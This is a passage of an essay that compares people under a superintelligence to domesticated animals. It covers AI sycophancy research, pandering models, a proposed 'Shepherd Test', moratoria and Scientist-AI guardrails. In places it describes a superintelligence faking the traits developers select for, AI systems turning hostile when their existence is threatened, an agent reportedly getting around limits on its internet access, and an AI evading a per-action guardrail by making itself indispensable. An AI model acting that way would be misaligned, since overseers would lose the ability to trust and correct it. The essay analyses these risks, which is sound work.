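Speech would do more good with a friendly AI. Owners often misread their animals, for instance by missing signs that a dog is in pain, whereas an AI could ask people what was wrong. But people can ask only for things they can imagine. A dog can't ask for a rabies vaccination and will struggle when the vet gives it one, and the owner is right to overrule it. A superintelligence might often believe it was in the owner's position, and people might be unable to tell whether it was right.

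A bigger difference is that people design and train the AI, whereas wolves had no say in what humans were like. Developers have power over AI for now because they decide what to build and what to put it in charge of. If they lose that power, their earlier choices will matter only through the motives they gave the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* says that people should certainly try to build an AI that cares about them, but that nobody yet knows how. If that is right, people have an advantage that wolves lacked, but they can't yet use it to make an AI care about them.

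AI systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that this will pass on human kindness. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that grown offspring care for their parents in only a few species. In humans, this trait arose from particular circumstances, such as long childhoods and grandparents who helped with the young. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could understand perfectly what people mean by devotion to one's parents and still want something that only resembles it.

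People often justify using animals by saying that animals are less intelligent, and Soffes worries that an AI could learn this reasoning from human writing and apply it to people. There is some evidence that models pick up human attitudes to animals. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, found biases against some species in image-recognition and language models. But human writing also includes laws against cruelty, obituaries for cats and centuries of argument that the strong shouldn't mistreat the weak. Developers also train models further after they have learned from text, which affects which of these attitudes a model acts on. So we can't safely infer from human writing that an AI would treat people badly or that it would treat them well. Both inferences also concern only the AI's motives, and an AI with kind motives would have just as much power over people.

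### An AI that prefers its own version of people

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that even an AI that liked people might not want to keep them as they are. If an AI somehow acquired a wish to preserve humanity, they expect that its other preferences would distort that wish. Conservationists want to preserve nature, for example, but if they had the technology, many would remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to change them first.

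*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* applies similar reasoning to curiosity. An AI that enjoyed studying interesting minds could build new ones, and human minds would almost never be the most interesting it could make. If it valued people as part of its history, it might keep only a record of them.

Dogs illustrate the argument better than mosquitoes do. People valued some traits of wolves, such as their sense of smell and their attachment to a group. Nobody planned the early stages of domestication, but over thousands of years it produced an animal with more of the traits people liked and fewer of those they didn't. Meanwhile, people killed most of the wolves near their farms. By 1970 the only wolves left in the United States outside Alaska were in northern Minnesota and on an island in Lake Superior. A superintelligence that wanted something humanlike could make its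 own version deliberately and much faster.

Wolves still exist, which is some evidence against the argument. Europe had about 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier, largely because people had decided to protect them. Many people now value wolves for being wild, so dogs can't replace them. An AI might likewise value people because it didn't make them. But the wolves' recovery depends on human opinion. In 2025 the European Union lowered their legal protection after complaints about attacks on livestock.

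The argument also assumes that the AI would be attached to a kind of creature rather than to particular individuals. Most owners wouldn't exchange an old dog for a better one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's essay *Rescuing Conservatism* defends this attitude, arguing that it is reasonable to cherish a valuable thing for itself and to keep it even if something more valuable could take its place. An AI that cherished people in this way wouldn't replace them. Their descendants would be less secure, just as an owner who would never part with her old spaniel may still choose a poodle next time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one possible outcome in which an AI keeps the last generation of people in modest comfort but prevents them from having children.

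Their argument also applies to the hope that a very weak preference for human survival would be enough, because keeping people alive would take so few resources. They consider an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or let those values change but steer them towards its own tastes. In their view, caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and an AI that barely missed it could be catastrophic.

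These examples show that an AI could interpret the phrase in many bad ways, but not how likely it is to do so. Current AI systems usually interpret ordinary requests as people mean them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, correctly, that understanding what people want is different from wanting to provide it. Nobody yet knows how often training would make a superintelligence want to provide it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the question will probably never arise, because they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone rather than keep anyone.

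### AI as the domestic animal

Some writers reverse the comparison, so that people are the breeders and AI is the dog. Klein (2015), in *Domination Versus Domestication*, observed that people had turned wolves into faithful dogs, and he hoped they could make AI into a trustworthy collaborator. He thought this would be much harder than building faster machines. His example was a satellite navigation system that tells a driver to turn left when this seems wrong. A friend with a map could answer the question "Are you sure?", but the system couldn't explain its directions. AI systems can now answer that question at length, though a fluent explanation doesn't always give the real reason.

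Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives a reason to expect domesticated AI to be safe. Natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, because these often outcompete the rest. Most dogs are gentle because breeders don't let aggressive ones reproduce. The article counts animals as domesticated to the extent that humans control their reproduction, so house cats that choose their own mates are only partly domesticated. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, because designers, customers and regulators decide which of them have successors. Most buyers want a friendly, cooperative AI, so companies have an incentive to provide one.

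The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this case more fully in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a response to the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armed forces is a form of natural selection and will produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection works differently when intelligent planners choose the traits, because the planners could choose docility even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

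This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would have an animal's drives, but it has limits. Breeders don't always want docility. Human Progress mentions that people bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals, and an army might want something similar from an AI. Domestication is incomplete even after thousands of years. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at slaughter. The article's ideal is the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends cuts of its own body to diners. The article says an AI should be equally willing to let people switch it off, but it doesn't explain how to make one like that.

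A more serious limit is one that Darwin noticed. In a passage that Human Progress quotes, he says that "man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on the whole machinery of life. Developers also select AI systems mainly by what they can observe. A superintelligence could understand what they were looking for and pretend to have it, which no dog has ever done. In every known case of domestication, the breeder has also been the better planner, so these cases are weak evidence about whether people could keep control of the reproduction of something that planned better than they did.

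Domestication could also work in both directions. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that a large gap in intelligence usually leads to submission and parasitism, not annihilation. It expects people to become dependent on helpful AI and compares them to the fierce wolves that became loyal companions. The comparison leaves out the wolves that people shot. It also stretches the word "domestication", because people could become dependent within a lifetime, without any change in their breeding. Whether or not this counts as domestication, customers who choose the most helpful AI year after year may get a docile machine and still end up unable to manage without it.

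### Testing an AI on weaker machines

If so much depends on an AI's motives, it would be useful to learn about them while people can still act on the results. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose looking at how an AI treats less capable agents. They call this the Shepherd Test, because a shepherd protects a flock but sometimes culls it.

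The IBM researchers take four components from the way humans treat animals. The AI must care for a weaker agent, manipulate or control it, use it for the AI's own purposes even if this does the weaker agent some harm, and morally justify its actions. Their example is a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for keeping the house clean, safe and efficient. It has no rules about the other machines, so researchers can see whether it frees the cleaning robot if that gets stuck, lets the pet reach its charger or switches off the toy to save energy.

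The formal version gives the AI four scores between 0 and 1. I measures how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals, C how far it controls their actions, K how much care it gives without direct benefit to itself, and P how much priority it gives to its own preservation. The AI passes if

I ≥ τ_I, C ≥ τ_C, K ≥ τ_K and P ≥ τ_P,

where each τ is a pass mark. The pass marks for use, control and self-preservation are well above 0.5, while the mark for care lies somewhere within a limited range.

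Suppose the pass marks are 0.8 for use, control and self-preservation and 0.3 for care. An AI that scored 0.9 on the first three and 0.4 on care would pass, while one that scored 0.9 on care and 0.2 on the rest would fail. The formula also scores self-preservation instead of moral justification, which the researchers call crucial.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which says that an AI that passed would recognise the dangers of domesticating humans and avoid doing so. Under the formula, an AI could pass only if it were highly controlling and ready to use others. The abstract offers a better interpretation, that an AI with these abilities has crossed a potentially dangerous threshold, which makes a pass a warning. But the researchers also suggest "Shepherd-compliant certification" for AI systems, which would make little sense on that interpretation.

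The proposal is conceptual, and the researchers report no results. The experiment would also be hard to interpret. A toy robot presumably feels nothing, so an AI that left it broken might have correctly judged that it didn't matter. How an AI treats one kind of weaker agent may not predict how it treats another, just as people treat dogs and pigs very differently. And an AI that knew people were watching might behave better. Still, watching how an AI uses power over something weaker is a sensible way to look for bad motives, and people should not trust a system that is needlessly cruel to creatures it believes can suffer.

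### Whether a domestic animal could be a citizen

Domestic animals might have a better position than pets do now. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that humans owe domestic animals citizenship in the communities they live in, because humans brought them into society and made them dependent on it. As citizens, the animals would have a right to live in the community, to have their interests count in decisions about the public good, and to help shape the rules.

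Dogs can't understand political proposals, so Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on the way people with severe cognitive disabilities can take part in public life. Someone who knows such a person well can learn what they want and help them express it, an arrangement the two philosophers call dependent agency. Dogs also show what they want, for example by choosing a path, seeking out a friend or refusing to go on. Citizenship would give them duties too, such as learning not to bite. People could still benefit from some animals without exploiting them, for instance by using the wool of sheep that need shearing anyway.

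The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks people should stop keeping pets. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton argue that a pet is legally property, so its owner largely decides how much its interests count. They would object even if the law changed, because people have bred pets to be compliant and to depend on humans for everything. They live with rescued dogs and think people should care for the animals that already exist but breed no more. Even if only two dogs were left in the world and every puppy could have a loving home, they would not let the dogs breed.

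Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that everyone depends on others for part of their life, and that there is nothing undignified about this. They also point out that people could end domestic species only by confining or sterilising almost every animal in them. They argue that if a group came into a society through injustice, the remedy is to give its members full standing, not to prevent more of them from being born.

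They are more convincing than Francione about dependence but less convincing about power. Citizen dogs would need humans to speak for them honestly and enforce their rights. A dog couldn't replace an interpreter who misrepresented it, and if people lost interest in the arrangement, the dogs could do nothing to save it.

People under a superintelligence would make much more capable citizens than dogs, because they could speak for themselves, follow an argument and propose laws. But their rights would have the same weakness as dogs' rights if only the AI could enforce them. Francione's remedy would be far worse for people than for dogs. An AI that shared his view of dependent creatures might care for everyone alive and allow no more births, which is close to one of the outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. People could tell the AI that they wanted children, which seems a decisive objection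 to ending births. Francione's reasoning applies better to the decision to create such dependence. He thinks people should never have made dogs dependent on them, and Sparrow says much the same about building an AI that people would depend on.

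## Predicting how people would act to please a dominant AI

Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligence would pander to it because their safety would depend on its favour. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, he says, and humans might do the same with an AI so that it was less likely to turn against them. He expects this even with a friendly AI, because people would know that it might not stay friendly. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the AI would respond. He adds that many women and many employees already know what it is like to study the wishes of someone who can make trouble for them at will.

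This prediction assumes that pleasing the powerful party works, or seems to, which his argument about freedom does not need to assume. Without that premise, a powerless person has no reason to try. People who live beneath a volcano can't stop it from killing them, but they bring it gifts only if they believe a god inside keeps track of who gives.

### How much effort pleasing would be worth

A small model with invented numbers shows what difference this premise makes. Suppose a person who makes no effort to please an AI has a 10% chance each year of losing its favour. If she spends effort e on pleasing it, the chance falls to

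0.10 × exp(−e).

Each unit of effort costs her 1 and removes about 63% of whatever risk is left. If losing favour would cost her L, her total expected cost for the year is

e + 0.10 × L × exp(−e).

The total is lowest when a little more effort would reduce the expected loss by the same amount, at e = ln(0.10 × L). With a loss of 50, the best effort is ln 5, or about 1.6, and the risk falls to 2%. With a loss of 500, it is ln 50, or about 3.9, and the risk falls to 0.2%. If she would lose 10 or less, the best effort is zero.

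| Starting risk | Loss | Does effort lower the risk? | Best effort | Remaining risk | Effort plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | Yes | 1.6 | 2% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 500 | Yes | 3.9 | 0.2% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 500 | No | 0 | 10% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | Yes | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | Yes | 3.9 | 0.002% | 4.9 |

The person in the third row is in the most danger but doesn't try to please the AI, because nothing she does makes a difference. So domination alone doesn't produce pandering. People pander when they believe the stronger party's favour depends on how they behave, even if that belief is false. Deference can also occur without domination. Pettit notes that a free person may have good reason to defer to someone whose affection or patronage she wants.

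The last two rows are about a friendlier AI, one a hundred times less likely to turn against her. She stops pandering if the loss is still 500, but if the loss is also a hundred times greater, she panders as much as before. This supports Sparrow, since people under a superintelligence could lose everything. But the model assumes that pandering reduces a tiny risk as effectively as a large one. If a friendly AI turned against people, the cause might be a hidden flaw in its motives, which pandering wouldn't fix.

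The model also suggests that rare punishment is poor evidence of a relaxed relationship. In the second row, the AI turns against only one person in 500 each year, yet people spend almost four times as much on pleasing it as they still expect to lose.

It is hard to predict what would please a superintelligence. An AI without vanity might be indifferent to compliments but care a great deal whether people built a rival to it or interfered with its projects. People would pander to such an AI mostly by obeying it and displaying loyalty.

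Sparrow writes about humanity as a whole, whereas a dog has its own owner to please. If the AI judged humanity as a whole, one person among eight billion could hardly affect the verdict and would have little reason to try. Governments might then pander to the AI by punishing citizens who annoyed it. If the AI judged people one by one, each would have a reason to please it, and they might compete. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled a contest in which employees make investment decisions using private information and the firm rewards them by how they rank against each other. Competition could turn the employees into yes men, whose decisions agreed too closely with preconceived ideas. The problem was milder when the firm had a separate pay contract with each employee. An AI that gave a limited number of privileges to its favourite people would be running this kind of contest.

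### Telling a superior what it already believes

Yes men can appear even under a boss who wants the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) traces them to how firms reward effort that they can't measure objectively. The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know some number, which an employee can estimate more accurately by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with his own rougher estimate.

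Suppose the number is the weight a bridge can bear. A careful engineer will usually get closer to the truth than a careless one, and so closer to her manager's guess, which makes comparing her figure with his a reasonable test of effort. But the comparison also rewards her for finding out what he thinks. If she calculates 60 tonnes and hears that he expects 100, she will earn more by reporting a figure nearer 100, and he will mistake his own opinion for confirmation.

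Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. He also finds that the desire to conform is likely to lead to more centralized decisions. A superintelligence might likewise consult people less as their answers became less useful.

*Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in this model should hide his opinion until the reports are in, whereas real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that they may have bosses of their own who would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with him. A superintelligence with nobody above it would not face the second pressure, but it would still find it hard to hide its opinions from people who had lived with its decisions for years.

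Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms can secure both effort and honesty with an optimally designed contract. If they are right, yes men are a sign of badly designed rewards, not an unavoidable result of rank. But people would have no court to enforce such a contract against a superintelligence.

Firms also have a cruder defence. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, expect them to make pay depend less on performance and to hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules, even when the rules are inefficient. An AI could similarly use rules to decide what each person receives, regardless of what that person says to it. Effort would then make no difference, as in the third row of the table, but the AI could set the risk far below 10%.

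The theory of yes men applies only where a superior needs reports from subordinates. A superintelligence could inspect a bridge itself, without relying on a report. It would have more trouble finding out what people want, because people know their own wants better than anyone else does, and no later test would show whether they had told the truth.

### Hiding what one wants, and ceasing to want it

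People can hide their wishes from one another as well as from a ruler. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A private preference is what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures" (Kuran, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). A person falsifies it by choosing to express a different preference in public.

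This can make opinion look settled when it isn't. Suppose all ten people in a village dislike one of the AI's rules. One will complain whatever the others do. Two will complain once two others have, and the remaining seven need three others, four others, and so on up to nine. Only the first person complains, because nobody is willing to be second. If one of the two who need two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she complains too, which brings in the next person, and so on until all ten are complaining. An AI that counted complaints would find one in the first case and ten in the second, although opinions of the rule were the same in both. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise so many people.

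People who falsify their preferences still know what they want, but the philosopher Jon Elster was interested in people who no longer do. In his essay *Sour grapes* (1982), he discusses the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would have to say that the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster replies that the fox's dislike is an adaptive preference. The fox has it only because he is sure he won't get any grapes, so it can't justify keeping them from him.

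LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people's preferences change unconsciously, which relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach. Pandering is different because people do it to get something. People might begin by praising an AI's decisions to stay safe and end up believing the praise because believing it is less tiring. The foreword to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* points out that if people's wants adapted without limit, anything anyone did would satisfy them. A friendly AI that aimed only to satisfy people would then have no reason to prefer one way of running the world to another.

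Adapting what we want to what we can get isn't always a mistake, though. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. If a painter loses her sight and takes up the piano, it would be odd to say she doesn't really enjoy music. Similarly, people who gave up competing with a superintelligence at mathematics and took up gardening might have chosen well. It would be more worrying if people stopped wanting a say in how the AI treats them, because the AI may be the reason they can't have one.

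### Breeding for tameness and charm

An owner can also get pleasing animals by choosing which ones breed, without any animal working out what will please the owner. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness alone. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, his team started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation. The foxes they picked whined for attention and wagged their tails when a person approached.

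Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, describes the results in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. The tamest class, which the team called the elite, made up 2% of the selected foxes in the sixth generation and later about 70%. She recalls that a stern, war-hardened general squatted to stroke an elite vixen's head.

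The team also reported floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, and many biologists concluded that selection for tameness had produced them. Lord, Larson and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced the foxes to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept unusually friendly foxes since the 1880s and most of these traits had already appeared. Curled tails and white patches were still more common in the selected foxes (about 9% and 12%) than in unselected ones (1% each), but slow-rising ears were very rare in both groups (0.23% and 0.17%). Lord and colleagues argued that chance could explain even large differences between such small populations.

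Trut rejected the criticism in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, though she accepted that a few of the fur-farm foxes had not been very fearful or aggressive. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder also replied to Lord and colleagues in *Straw Foxes* (2020). A later genetic study, described by the University of Illinois, confirmed that the Novosibirsk foxes had the same origins as other farm-bred foxes and found that they were among the most genetically diverse captive populations. Their diversity makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, because small populations that change by chance usually become less diverse.

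The dispute is mainly about the foxes' ears, tails and coats, and it has not overturned the result that matters here. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in social development, but add that the change was fast because the founders already varied in tameness. When Belyaev tried the experiment with wild river otters, few would breed in captivity, and the project ended.

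People vary in how agreeable they are, and some of this variation is inherited, so selection could make people more eager to please an AI. But it would be slow. Six generations took six years in foxes and would take about 150 in people. A programme as strict as Belyaev's would also stop 95% of men from having children, which would be a more urgent problem than growing docility. Selection could work much faster on institutions. If the AI gave more electricity and money to the schools, newspapers and towns it liked, the others would have to imitate them or close, and public life could become more flattering to the AI within a few years.

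A study of shelter dogs shows that the traits that win favour may be a poor match for the traits that deserve it. In *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013) filmed 29 bull-breed dogs at four British shelters. An experimenter stood in front of each kennel for two minutes with one hand held out. The researchers counted each dog's facial movements, focusing on one that raises the inner eyebrow and makes the eyes look larger and more puppy-like. They then compared the counts with how many days each dog waited for a home, leaving out two dogs with unusually long stays.

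Dogs that raised their brows more often found homes sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.50. The fitted curve predicted a stay of about 50 days for a dog that raised its brows five times in the two minutes, 35 days for ten raises and 28 days for fifteen. Each additional raise shortened the predicted stay by less, just as extra effort brings diminishing gains in the model of pandering. Dogs that wagged their tails for longer waited longer for a home, although people usually take wagging as a sign of friendliness. Waller and colleagues say it is quite possible that the eyebrow movement has nothing to do with how good a pet the dog will be.

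This is weak evidence. The study included only 27 dogs, and none of the dozen or so correlations the researchers tested remained significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. They also used adoption as a stand-in for breeding, although many shelters neuter dogs before rehoming them. The dogs probably didn't know which movements appealed to adopters. Sparrow's remark that pets work to please their owners implies more strategy than the study supports.

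### Whether it would help if the AI saw through flattery

A superintelligence would probably be very good at spotting flattery. This sounds like a cure for pandering, but in the model a partial cure makes things worse. Let k be the share of a person's effort that gets past the AI. The chance of losing favour is then 0.10 × exp(−ke), and the best effort is

e = ln(0.10 × L × k) / k,

or zero if 0.10 × L × k is 1 or less. With a loss of 500 and an AI that sees through half of what she does, the person's best effort rises from 3.9 to 6.4, because she has to work harder to be safe. If only a tenth gets through, it rises to about 16. She gives up entirely once 2% or less gets through, but then she faces the full 10% risk again.

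Detecting flattery therefore helps people only if the AI also stops withdrawing its favour from those who fail to please it. If people believed it had stopped, they would have no reason to flatter it, and it would hardly need to detect flattery. But a long history of kindness would not prove that the kindness was unconditional.

People would still perform for an AI that punished flattery or rewarded independence, but in a different way. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* analyses people who disobey an instruction to look capable. When only they know how good their information is, disobeying suggests that it is very good. People who heard that the AI admired frankness could stage some disagreements for it, probably over minor matters.

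Kim and Ryu also say that people can conform for an innocent reason, because a superior's instruction contains information. A sensible person who disagreed with a superintelligence about medicine would usually change her mind, because the AI would probably be right. An observer would struggle to tell her from a flatterer, since both would agree with the AI almost all the time.

If an AI could always tell when people were hiding their views, those who had come to share its views would be safest, so people would have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that it was right. Better detection could therefore turn what Kuran calls preference falsification, where people misrepresent what they want, into what Elster calls adaptive preferences, where people's wants change to fit their circumstances. People would then answer the AI honestly, but it would already have changed what they wanted.

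### How pandering would mislead an AI that asks

Sparrow considers whether people could avoid domination if the AI asked them what they wanted and then did it. Pandering would damage this arrangement even if the AI meant well. Suppose the AI asks 100 townspeople whether it should take over from their elected council. Seventy want to keep the council and thirty would prefer the AI. If half of the seventy give the answer they think the AI wants, it counts 65 people for the takeover and 35 against. It then takes over against the wishes of most of the town, believing it has a mandate.

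If the AI knew that half of its opponents were hiding their views, it could correct the result by doubling the 35 who spoke up to 70. But the share who hide would differ from one question to the next. People have far more reason to lie about whether the AI has too much power than about ice cream, so their answers would be least reliable on the questions where a friendly AI most needed the truth.

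Survey researchers have a partial remedy. Each person secretly tosses a coin before answering the question "Do you object to the AI taking over?" They say yes if the coin lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. On average, 50 of the townspeople get heads and say yes, and 35 of the 70 real objectors get tails and say yes truthfully, which makes 85. The AI subtracts 50 and doubles the remaining 35 to get 70, without learning who objects. The method works only if people trust that nobody can see the coin, which they might not in a town full of the AI's cameras. It also doesn't help with people whose wants have already adapted.

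Researchers who train today's AI systems on human opinions have studied another kind of dishonest answer, in which people exaggerate to get their own way. Suppose three people share a room and a system sets the temperature to the average of their requests. They want 18, 20 and 22 degrees, so honest requests would produce 20. If the third person asks for 28, she gets the 22 she wanted. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) says that developers largely ignore such misreporting and average people's feedback.

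Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing training methods can produce a substantially misaligned system even if only one person in a group reports their preferences strategically. They also prove that any method that gives nobody a reason to misreport must perform worse than the best possible method by a factor equal to the number of people. As a compromise, they propose a method that uses a cautious version of the median. Under certain assumptions about the data, it gives people almost no reason to misreport and approaches the best result as more people take part.

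In the shared room, the median of 18, 20 and 28 is still 20, so exaggerating would have gained the third person nothing. But a median doesn't protect against pandering. If all three believe the AI likes rooms at 24 degrees and ask for 24, the median is 24. Methods like this assume that people care about the outcome and will misstate their preferences to get the one they want, but a panderer cares mostly about what the AI thinks of her and may accept an outcome she dislikes.

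### Language models that flatter their users

Current AI systems have a similar incentive to please people. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. The resulting models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines how a user's stated opinion affects 13 versions of open models, from before and after this later training. The paper recounts an earlier study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of task. Sharma's team also analysed the human judgements behind one company's training data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.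 Both people and the automated scorers trained to imitate them sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

Approval may be only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one team found sycophancy in models that had learned only from text, although this result did not hold for OpenAI's models at that stage. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training helped models resist it. A model could learn some flattery from human writing, which contains plenty of it, and approval could then add more.

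A chatbot can learn to flatter its users without fearing them. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned approval, so the process is more like Belyaev's selective breeding of foxes for tameness than a courtier's calculations. The raters simply picked the answers they liked, without asking for flattery. A friendly AI that favoured people whose answers it found helpful could likewise encourage flattery without meaning to.

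*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) treats flattery and hostility by AI systems as two strategies within one relationship, where a system flatters in ordinary conditions and becomes hostile when its existence is threatened. This interpretation is not yet established, but the model of pandering suggests that people might behave in much the same way. Someone who expects to lose everything whatever she does has no reason to keep pleasing the AI and little to lose by resisting it.

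In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users so much that it had become unreliable. Many users had complained publicly, and they had no reason to fear that the chatbot would retaliate. A superintelligence surrounded by flatterers would need similar complaints to discover its mistake, but the people around it would be afraid to complain.

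## Judging proposals for avoiding the pet's position

People can still complain about today's AI systems, and developers can still withdraw them, so there is time to choose arrangements that would keep both possible. Some proposals would prevent a large gap in power, others would restrain the stronger side, and one would accept the gap and rely on loving care. A fair way to judge them is by what they would do for equal moral status, freedom from domination, fair exchange and equal regard. None of them can change anyone's moral status, which depends on what a being is like, but they can make the stronger side more or less likely to respect it.

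### Not building a superintelligence, or delaying it

Sparrow's own answer is that people who value their freedom have strong reason not to build a superintelligence. If nobody builds one, people keep whatever equality they now have with one another, and no AI has power over them. They also don't have to guess what motives it would have.

By 2026 this position had organised support. According to Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, more than 133,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development, and the House of Lords debated a moratorium early that year. Rost also cites researchers who argue that nobody may build a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. Republicans have reason to agree, because a few companies are making a choice that could end everyone's freedom,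 and most people have little chance to contest it.

Some developers also slowed down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate how fast they advance in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The companies chose to make these pauses and could end them at will, and they aimed to make development safer rather than to stop it.

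A research pause has worked before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on safety principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, and the work resumed under new rules. But few laboratories could do those experiments at the time, and none stood to lose a fortune by waiting.

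A ban on superintelligence would probably get harder to enforce over time. Suppose a dangerous system takes $1 billion of computing today and the cost halves every year. After ten years it would take about $1 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Inspectors would then have to watch far more of the world's computers, and someone would have to keep the inspectors in check. Keeping them in check is at least a familiar problem, since courts and voters already restrain the police.

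Delay would not remove every danger, either. The specialists Darrach interviewed in 1970 expected governments to hand economic and military planning to computers, and this could happen with systems well short of superintelligence. A pause would be wasted if years passed without progress on safeguards, and it would not be a real pause if inspectors kept finding large undeclared data centres. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest treating a ban as plan A and their own legal proposals as plan B, and most of the ideas below also seem best treated as plan B.

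### Building capable systems that are not agents

Bengio and colleagues think people could have many of the benefits of AI without building machines that pursue goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. A doctor could ask how likely a new drug is to shrink a tumour, or which experiment would best test this, but people would decide whether to run the experiment.

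Such a system could still change the world through its answers. If it forecast that a candidate would lose an election, her supporters might stay at home and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They would also keep its training objective independent of its effects on the real world, so that it doesn't learn to choose answers for their consequences. They expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate, because its training has a single best solution and a larger system would come closer to it. This is a research plan, and it is uncertain whether a system that understood the world so well would stay free of goals.

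A Scientist AI that really had no goals could not be a master in Pettit's sense, but its owners could. A government with the only copy might predict a protest before the protesters had agreed to hold one, and citizens would need laws and courts to restrain that government. Republican thinkers have worked on the problem of restraining governments since ancient Rome and have at least some idea of what helps.

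The usual objection to AI that only answers questions is that people will want it to do more. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act for themselves will be more capable and more profitable than systems that only advise, so competition will favour them. Turning an adviser into an agent might also be easy. A programmer could write a program that has the adviser rank a thousand possible actions by their chance of making money, carries out the top-ranked one, and repeats.

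In case society builds agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance of various harms from each action an agent proposed and block the action if the risk was too high. The risk limit would have to be extremely low. If an agent takes a million actions a day and each independently carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster that day is about 63%.

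Some harms would also be hard to catch by checking one action at a time. An AI could make itself indispensable through thousands of helpful acts, none of which would trigger the guardrail. With or without a guardrail, an early sign of trouble would be officials approving whatever the system recommended, because they would then be making the decisions only formally.

### Institutions that keep an AI answerable

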